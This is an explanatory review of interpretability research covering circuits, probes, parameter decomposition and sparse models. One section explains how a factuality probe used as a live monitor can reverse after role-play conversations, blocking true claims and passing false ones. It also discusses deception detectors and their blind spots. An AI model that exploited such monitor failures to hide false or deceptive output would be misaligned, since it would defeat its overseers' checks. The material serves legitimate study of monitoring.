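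| Parts of the circuit | Share that recurs across examples (median) | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and neuron blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits made of large components are stable mainly because they contain the same neuron blocks whatever the task. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were neuron blocks. We learn very little about such a block from a label like "part of the addition circuit". Single neurons are more specific to a task, but few recur from one example to the next, so labels based on a handful of examples may not apply to others.

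Some larger parts seem to be exceptions that are fairly specific to one task. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. In one comparison, changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

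### When researchers can list every input

Language models have far too many possible prompts to test them all. One might hope that the disagreements would disappear in a network small enough for researchers to know every weight and run every input. A version of the AND unit shows why they may not. Put it beside a second unit and subtract:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

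If we read any y above 0.5 as "yes", the network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y | "x1 OR x2" | Number of inputs that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The unit h2 computes AND, but h1 could have either of two role labels. If h1 computes OR, the algorithm is "one or the other, but not both". If h1 counts the inputs that are on, the algorithm is "count, then subtract two if both are on". Both algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs and predict the network's answer after every swap of h1 or h2 between inputs. For example, if we give h1 the value 2 when only one input is on, y becomes 2 and the answer is still "yes", as both algorithms predict.

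In this case the two labels are compatible, because OR is a coarser version of the count. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and searched exhaustively for explanations that current tests would accept. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's units could be labelled with logic gates in about 536 ways that fit the activations. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where the intermediate steps might be. They found 159 perfect matches as measured by interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

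As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations, each a labelled circuit, rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but more than one remained.

The tests in this study are fairly permissive. A circuit passes if it works with the rest of the network removed, which allows the same kind of artificial path as in GPT-2, and an algorithm doesn't have to account for the units it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of causal abstraction, which do require an account of those units, might eliminate many of the rival explanations. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough. They also consider a more relaxed response, accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network.

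Researchers have also disagreed about a somewhat larger network without any exhaustive search. Its task is to combine two operations from a finite group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. A common example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. There are 14,400 possible pairs of reorderings, and a computer can run the network on all of them in moments.

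In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that small networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network works out the product for its two inputs and then scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ )

which is highest when c is the right answer. Stander and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and described a different algorithm. They argued that the units sort the operations into sets called cosets. For example, one can sort the 120 reorderings into five sets of 24 according to where the first object ends up. If the first reordering moves that object to third place and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined operation moves it to fifth. Enough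 facts of this kind determine the answer without multiplying any matrices.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu and colleagues re-examined the networks and found structure in the weights that neither earlier explanation had described. They used it to connect the two explanations and to write a compact proof of the networks' accuracy. For many networks trained on S5, the proof guaranteed high accuracy with less computation than running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

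So this dispute is weaker evidence for rival algorithms than the XOR results are. The first two teams had not used all the information in the weights, and a closer analysis reconciled their accounts. The dispute does show that a role label can fit a network's behaviour on every input, and pass several further tests, while leaving out much of how the network works.

The view that the weights fix the label faces a moderate problem. The weights do fix h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and they rule out many proposed algorithms. But they don't determine whether the label should be "OR" or "counts the inputs" unless we add a standard for good explanations, such as how much a label lets us prove. A defender of the view can add one, but the label then depends on that standard as well as on the weights.

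The view that a label holds only for a given set of inputs has a similar problem. Everyone in these disputes agreed on the inputs, so specifying them is not enough to make a role label definite. The word-frequency study also suggests that this view is easy to overstate, because a circuit can change with the sample of text while the roles of its main heads stay the same.

Facts about the outside world are least useful for identifying which mechanism a network uses. They may establish that its inputs represent reorderings of objects. But the network was trained to give correct answers, and both matrices and cosets produce them, so its history and purpose don't establish which of the two it uses.

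## Does a direction keep its meaning during a conversation?

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its input grows because the model processes the whole conversation so far at every step. Researchers usually train a probe on short prompts and name the resulting direction after the concept it detects. If the name is correct only for inputs like those prompts, it could become wrong partway through a conversation.

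### A "factuality" direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions in Google's Gemma 3 27B keep their meaning during a conversation. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each question so that the opposite answer is correct. This makes "yes" correct as often as "no", so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes". They gave Gemma each question with both answers and recorded the residual stream at the answer. They then used logistic regression as the probe, to find the direction that best separates correct from incorrect answers.

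They summarise how well the direction works on a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means the probe mostly scores the incorrect answer higher than the correct one. The score is φ = w·h + b, where w is the direction, h is the activation and b is a constant, so b cancels out of the margin. Since w is fixed, only a change in the activations can make the margin negative.

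In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two examples of false answers followed. The margin on general facts turned negative within three turns, as did the margin for an "ethics" direction found in the same way. Gemma's own accuracy on the general questions fell from 99% to 12%.

One explanation is that the probe had found the answer the model is supposed to give, which on ordinary prompts is also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by what is actually true, and refitted the direction. They used this new direction for the conversations.

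### Replayed conversations

One conversation was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers simply inserted them as though it had. The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin on questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed too:

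| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

People can dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are correct, but the chakra questions are less ambiguous. The margin also reversed when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of being given a finished script.

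Other conversations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. Stories had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it only a little more. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change.

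The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the answer is "yes". With no prior conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more inclined to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more inclined to say "no". On the consciousness questions, the effect hardly depended on the conversation. A label that describes a direction's effect can therefore hold in one conversation and fail in another. The experiment doesn't show that Gemma uses the factuality direction, because the researchers steered along a different one.

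### Three explanations of the reversal

The direction may have changed its meaning. On this explanation, "factuality" was the right label on short prompts, and the conversation made it wrong.

Alternatively, the label may have been wrong from the start, and the direction always stood for something like "what the model's current role would assert". On short prompts the role is an honest assistant, so nobody would notice the difference. This would be a mistake like "Negative Name Mover", a label that fitted an attention head only on the sentences used to study it.

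Another possibility is that the direction still represents what the model treats as true, but the conversation changed what that is. Lampinen and colleagues doubt this because the margin changes so quickly with the role in the two-sided argument. They think role-play describes the results better than a change of belief.

If the label was wrong from the start, the original direction should reverse whenever a role would assert something false, even in a single short prompt. It did so on opposite day. The refitted direction is harder to explain this way, because it gives the right ranking on opposite day even though the role asserts the reverse. This rules out the possibility that the refitted direction tracks what the role would say. It could still track what the role sincerely believes, because somebody playing opposite day still knows the right answer. The chakras conversation changes both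 what the role would say and what it sincerely believes.

In a better experiment, researchers would train a probe on prompts where the truth differs from what the role believes, then apply that probe, unchanged, throughout a long conversation. At the end, they would train a second probe on general and topic questions together and test it on questions left out of its training.

| Fixed probe at the end | Second probe | Best explanation |
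|---|---|---|
| Still correct | Correct | The original label was wrong |
| Reversed on the topic | Correct, along a different direction | The direction's meaning changed |
| Reversed on the topic | Fails on the topic | The model's own assessment may have changed |

The second probe needs general questions because a probe trained only on the topic could succeed by reversing the role's beliefs.

### Probes that separate truth from the role

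Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the wrong-label explanation in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained there could equally be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. On rival prompts they are always opposite, so

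AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a reversed ranking. In versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the ally-trained probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

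The result doesn't extend to every case. The probe trained on both kinds of prompt may just detect a copy of the bit in the prompt. When Jayabahu applied such a probe unchanged to a version where the model had to infer the bit, its score fell as low as 0.282. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes did not reverse. Researchers therefore have to test in each case which label fits a probe outside its training data.

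Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to the experiment on roles. They prompted three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested true and false answers under the same character prompt. Several probes from earlier work did badly. One had an AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B of 0.901 when only the false answers had a character prompt, but 0.328 when the true answers had it too. Many of these probes seemed to track whether an answer follows instructions. When the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it, nearly all of them scored the wrong one as more truthful.

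Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the character test in Llama and at least 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B and the third model. In Llama, it also ranked the answers perfectly when the prompt gave the character a private false belief. So this probe tracks the truth even when the character's belief differs, at least on short prompts.

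The new probe's training data closely resemble the data for the opposite-day refit, yet the refitted direction reversed in the same Gemma model. A lack of training examples that call for wrong answers therefore can't fully explain the reversal. The long conversation may matter, but the two probes also differ in their training questions and in the token they are applied to. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help separate these explanations, but von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts and leave long conversations to future work.

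Role-play also left truth scores mostly unchanged in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). Models played historical figures such as Darwin, and the researchers used probes to score claims those people would have accepted but which are now known to be false. Prompts and up to 32 biographical questions and answers changed what the models said, but the claims still mostly scored like false statements. Fine-tuning Llama on a character's answers raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended such claims only 14% of the time, which also suggests they were playing a role. The scored claims were in the user's message, but moving them to the model's turn, so that the model asserted them itself, gave similar results.

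*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) directly tests whether a direction keeps its meaning over several turns. Tran trained a probe on whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept the probe fixed for later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model switched to the correct answer and when it repeated a wrong one. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. Results from Llama 3 8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

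Some directions seem to keep their labels. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity through ten-turn conversations in eight models. After the first turn, the probes still separated conversations with opposite instructions in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and clearly in 31. The scores drifted, but a score can drift because the quantity it measures has changed, so drift alone doesn't show that the label has failed.

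The evidence favours the explanation that probes trained only on ordinary prompts were given the wrong label. But no experiment has yet ruled out that the refitted direction changes meaning.

### Structure learned from the context

A model can also rearrange its representations without playing any role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. They measured how far apart neighbours were in activation space:

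E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average recent activation for word i. As the walk got longer, E fell, and the activations came to resemble the grid when plotted along their main directions of variation. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other in layer 26, as they are on the ring.

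The new structure doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two main directions of variation, and a ring in the scrambled order appeared in the next two. A label for the usual circle would still have been correct, although the model was by then following the scrambled order. A rearrangement may also have little effect on behaviour, since *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models form such structures but struggle to use them.

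Context also affects the direction that separates true from false statements. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared this direction with and without added context in four models. The two versions were nearly at right angles in early layers but converged in the middle ones. Context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge changed the representation more than context that agreed with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already found that even irrelevant context can move a statement's representation along such a direction.

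Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are badly suited to representations that develop over a text. SAE training adds up a separate penalty R for each token, with weight λ. In Bayesian terms, this treats the feature strengths z at different tokens as independent:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

An SAE also assumes that a token late in a text needs about as many features as an early one. In real models, activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, and the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, SAE features grouped the words as if it were a noun. Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. The predictable part grouped the words correctly.

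Lampinen and colleagues go further and argue that the usual interpretation of SAEs wrongly assumes that features have fixed meanings. Their conversations support this, but Lubana and colleagues' mathematical result is about when features are active, not what they mean. The proposed replacement also uses a single fixed dictionary of directions, so a direction's label could still become wrong after a conversation about chakras.

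### Monitors that depend on a fixed label

Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes on live models and lets them stop a reply. If a developer used this software to stop replies that the original factuality direction marks as false, then after the chakras conversation it would tend to stop true statements about chakras and let false ones through. Testing the probe on known facts during the conversation might not reveal the problem, because general facts kept their positive margin.

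A probe can also fail on long inputs even when its label is still correct. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long prompts. This was partly because the scores were averaged across tokens, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 counted for only 1% of the average. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped, though it would not correct a direction whose scores had reversed.

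Kramár and colleagues also passed the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone. But a reversed probe can give wrong answers with high confidence, and those cases would never reach the language model. Training the probe on more varied conversations should help, although Jayabahu points out that developers may have no labelled examples of deception from a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

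A monitor could instead copy each claim into a fresh prompt and score it there, since the label has better support in that setting. This would require running the model again, and it would test the claim but not show whether the model was being deceptive in the conversation. The monitor would also repeat the model's ordinary mistakes. Even with no conversation, Gemma answered 22% of the chakra questions incorrectly.

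## Can parameters be given labels that hold on all inputs?

Labels for neurons, heads and directions have often failed when the text changed, although the weights stayed the same. Perhaps researchers have been labelling the wrong parts. If training puts several mechanisms in the same matrices, a head will seem to do different things on different texts, even if each mechanism inside it always does the same thing. MAPS analyses each head as a whole, so it can't separate these mechanisms. Some researchers have tried to split a network's weights into simpler parts, or to train networks with so few nonzero weights that each weight might have its own label.

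### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices. The simplest kind has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction V from the activations and writes a single direction U. A matrix W made of such parts turns an activation vector a into

W a = U₁(V₁·a) + U₂(V₂·a) + U₃(V₃·a) + …

If a is at right angles to V₂, the second part adds nothing at that token. Singular value decomposition, which Gentile and colleagues used on attention heads, also gives rank-one parts. But it can't produce more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and it doesn't account for what later layers do with the result. Parameter decomposition allows more parts, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition, and it selects the parts by their effect on the network's final output.

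The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each of its parts was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a hundred parts took as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, used rank-one parts and tested them by random ablation, mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced the next version, which added an adversary to search for the most damaging ablations, and used it to decompose a whole language model.

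Their method looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of these parts as possible on any one input, and removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. To make the sum exact, the researchers add a remainder Δ, defined as whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

A second network learns which parts the model needs. It takes the model's activations on a text and gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. If g is 0, one should be able to remove the part at that token, fully or partly, without changing the output. If g is 1, removing it should change the output. To test these values, the researchers run the model with altered weights:

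W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …, with each m between that part's g and 1

A part with an importance of 1 is kept in full, while a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should hardly change, as measured by KL divergence, whichever permitted multipliers are used.

This test is stricter than removing all the unneeded parts at once. If one part adds 5 along some direction and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together could class both as unneeded. Removing just one shifts the activation by 5, so the stricter test counts both as needed. Nobody can try every combination of thousands of parts, so one loss is computed with random multipliers and another with the most damaging multipliers that gradient ascent can find.

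| Loss | What it penalises | Computed on text? |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in output under random multipliers | Yes |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the worst multipliers found | Yes |
| Importance | High importances | Yes |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens | Yes |
| Remainder | A large Δ | No |

The frequency loss discourages the method from merging two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

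Only the loss on the remainder does without text, and it can't determine the parts, because a matrix is the sum of rank-one parts in endlessly many ways. Take a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged. One can split it into a part for each axis, which read and write (1, 0) and (0, 1), or into a part for each diagonal, which read and write the directions of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If later layers use everything it passes on, the number of parts needed is:

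| Activation | Split by axes | Split by diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) or (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The split by axes needs fewer parts if the text produces only activations of the first kind, and the split by diagonals needs fewer if it produces only the second kind. So the inputs help determine which parts there are to label, even though every candidate part is a piece of the same weights.

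### Parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. To see how well the parts reproduce the model, they measured the loss of the version built from the parts on new text and found when in training the original model had reached the same loss.

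| What runs | Loss | Share of training that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Parts with random permitted multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

All the parts together closely match the original model. The needed parts alone predict text only as well as the model did after about a tenth of its training, so a list of them omits much of what it learned. This is still a fairly good result for current methods, since an earlier study reached the equivalent of 10% of training after replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder.

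An adversary can also find weak points in the decomposition. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts clearly matter. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary could defeat a decomposition that people would consider correct by combining small amounts of noise from many unused parts. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough.

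The results for attention bear on heads that do several jobs. Leaving out an adjustment for distance, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

score = Σ (V_Q·a)(U_Q·U_K)(V_K·b)

Here a is the activation at the token that attends, and b is the activation at the token that might receive attention. In layer 1, head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so one would normally call it a previous-token head. One pair of query and key parts, active at nearly every token, produces this behaviour. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, and this second pair makes tokens attend to them from further away. Each behaviour can therefore have its own label, but neither label belongs to a particular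 head because both pairs work across several heads.

Another query part responds strongly to "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs. It influences attention only if a matching key part responds to an earlier word, so it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" precedes the verb. In "she is", the part is still highly active but usually makes no difference. A label for when the part is active would therefore differ from a label for when it matters, and researchers use both kinds. Some parts have no simple label of either kind. For example, one in the first layer is active on women's names but also in scientific text.

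A small circuit of these parts can also easily mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts by themselves raise this to 0.895, and they form two plausible paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other recognising that a pronoun might follow "lost". When an adversary turned other parts partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 parts, selected to withstand such interference, kept it at 0.443. For "The prince lost", a similar search found a circuit of 160 parts, which shares 95 parts with the princess circuit at the same positions. The two prompts therefore share much of their mechanism, but this is mostly not visible in the pairs of six-part circuits.

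Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their parts with transcoders, which imitate a block of neurons with a wider and sparser network. At the same level of sparsity, the parts damaged the model's predictions less. However, the parts had been trained to preserve the final output, and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations. When the researchers matched the training objectives, the parts no longer had a clear advantage, though they still performed better when tested on an objective they weren't trained on. To compare readability, the researchers gave a language model a set of passages, all but one of which activated the same part or feature, and had it pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, it did about as well with parts as with ordinary transcoder features.

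The transcoders and the decomposition differed more clearly when the researchers changed how many features or parts were available. Larger transcoders used more features, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones. The decomposition used about the same number of parts whether it had half or four times as many available as in the original setup. This suggests that the number of parts it uses depends more on the model and its training text than on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

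Finally, they tried to edit the model by hand. They chose a layer-2 part for punctuation that starts an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the token "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a matrix, produced the same change with fewer side effects when given 947 training examples. With 10 examples, it disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did but other text more. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they chose a favourable case, since several parts deal only with emoticons. Even so, the label let them predict what a change to the weights would do, which is good evidence that the label describes the model.

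### Decomposing a model for two prompts

Decomposing a model for very narrow text shows more clearly how much the parts depend on the text. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed the same 67-million-parameter model for only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They found 77 parts, whereas the same two prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. The method can merge two parts that are always active together in the same proportion on the chosen prompts, because nothing in those prompts distinguishes them.

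Training on the two prompts alone also makes the effects of removing a part on other text unpredictable, because the prompts' activations cover only a few directions and the parts can have arbitrary values in all the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also trained on ordinary text, with a catch-all part for whatever the two prompts don't use. In a 12-layer model, they could then erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the output directions of matching parts, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in natural code. They tried only two swaps, and short memorised phrases are probably among the easiest things to edit.

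Even with the same text, decomposition doesn't always produce the same parts. When Goodfire repeated the full decomposition with another random seed, the directions of the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several rank-one parts, like the matrix that passes on two numbers, can be split up in many ways. But the parts can also drift away from the original mechanism, or training may stop too early. Whatever the cause, two teams could label different parts of identical weights.

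The preference for few parts may also hide backup mechanisms, such as GPT-2's Backup Name Movers. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate layers, either of which was enough, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts. An importance of 0 therefore shows at most that the model can do without a part on that input, and the part may still duplicate another part.

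### Single weights in sparse models

Researchers can avoid having to find parts by training a model whose weights are easier to label. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary dense model, a single weight usually takes part in many computations. A sparse model has far fewer connections, so each remaining weight might have a clearer function.

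In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights can be given labels that hold on all inputs. They set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. For each weight, a language model then read the passages that accounted for 90% of the change and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program that selects tokens. For one weight in the Python model, the best rule selects the words "import" and "from".

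Scoring a rule involves comparing four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L_off is the loss with the weight removed at every token. L_rule is the loss with the weight kept only at the tokens the rule selects, and L_rest is the loss with it kept only at the other tokens.

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

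Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply gives a loss of 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. The rule for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens. A rule that selected half the tokens at random would score about 0.5. The researchers chose each rule on one slice of text and scored it on others, because a rule might describe only the text used to choose it. In their strictest test, the average score across ten new slices must reach 0.75 and be reliably higher than expected for an uninterpretable weight.

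| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports that 12% to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description. That range matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. A workshop abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the results for one new slice, which are 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones. The 15.0% and 9.6% figures are better for labels that should hold across a whole distribution.

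These percentages are shares of the nonzero weights in a sample from the neuron blocks. About 98% to 99% of the sparse models' weights are zero, and "does nothing" is a correct label for each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include these zeros when they conclude that the great majority of parameters have explanations.

In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained when the researchers changed the sample of text, compared with 47% in Pythia. This is good evidence that the sparse models' scores reflect the weights and not a particular sample, as long as the text is of the same kind. The percentages are less certain, because they changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

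These labels can be more specific than a neuron's label. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but different weights into it matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model is active on verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activity on those verbs, and others lower it on "thought" and "believed".

Whether a weight gets a label also depends on what the rules can express. One weight helps to stop the model from closing a quotation too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. None of the rules can refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person, so some unlabelled weights may also have consistent functions. Even a successful rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

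In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained both story models and also warned that small circuits extracted from a sparse model for a narrow task may not reflect how the model performs it. The labels for single weights largely avoid this problem, because researchers test each weight with the rest of the model running. But these are labels for sparse models, and the near-zero rates in dense models suggest that single weights are the wrong parts to label there.

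### Connections between features that never meet

Instead of labelling the weights, one can use them to calculate how labelled features affect each other. Suppose that feature A writes to the residual stream and a later feature B reads from it. The strength of their direct connection is

w = (direction A writes) · (direction B reads)

Once researchers have the two features, the connection w between them doesn't depend on any text. Anthropic's interpretability team calls such connections virtual weights. In a 2025 paper published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team described a few in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make good sense. For example, features for the sums 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 connect to features that promote numbers ending in 5. But the team found most connections between features hard to understand.

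Superposition explains part of the difficulty. Because the features' directions can't all be at right angles, unrelated features get connected by accident. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a magnitude of around 0.06. Among 17 million pairs, some will exceed 0.3 by chance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. The researchers suspected these were interference, meaning accidental connections that don't help the model.

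To filter them out, the researchers multiplied each connection by a measure of how often and how strongly its features are active together. In one version,

adjusted w = w × E[activation of A × activation of B] / E[activation of B]

where E is the average over a body of text. If w is 0.4 but the features never occur together, the adjusted value is 0. If w is only 0.1 but A has an average activation of 2 when B is active, the adjusted value is about 0.2. The weaker connection now ranks higher, and the ranking depends on the text as well as the weights.

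This filter can also remove connections that matter. If A always prevents B from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the adjusted value is 0 despite A's effect on B. This would be a problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread paper, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". This suppression helps explain when the model makes up an answer.

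*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrated interference directly in a one-layer transformer. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh this connection, so it has very little effect, and any effect it has makes the predictions worse.

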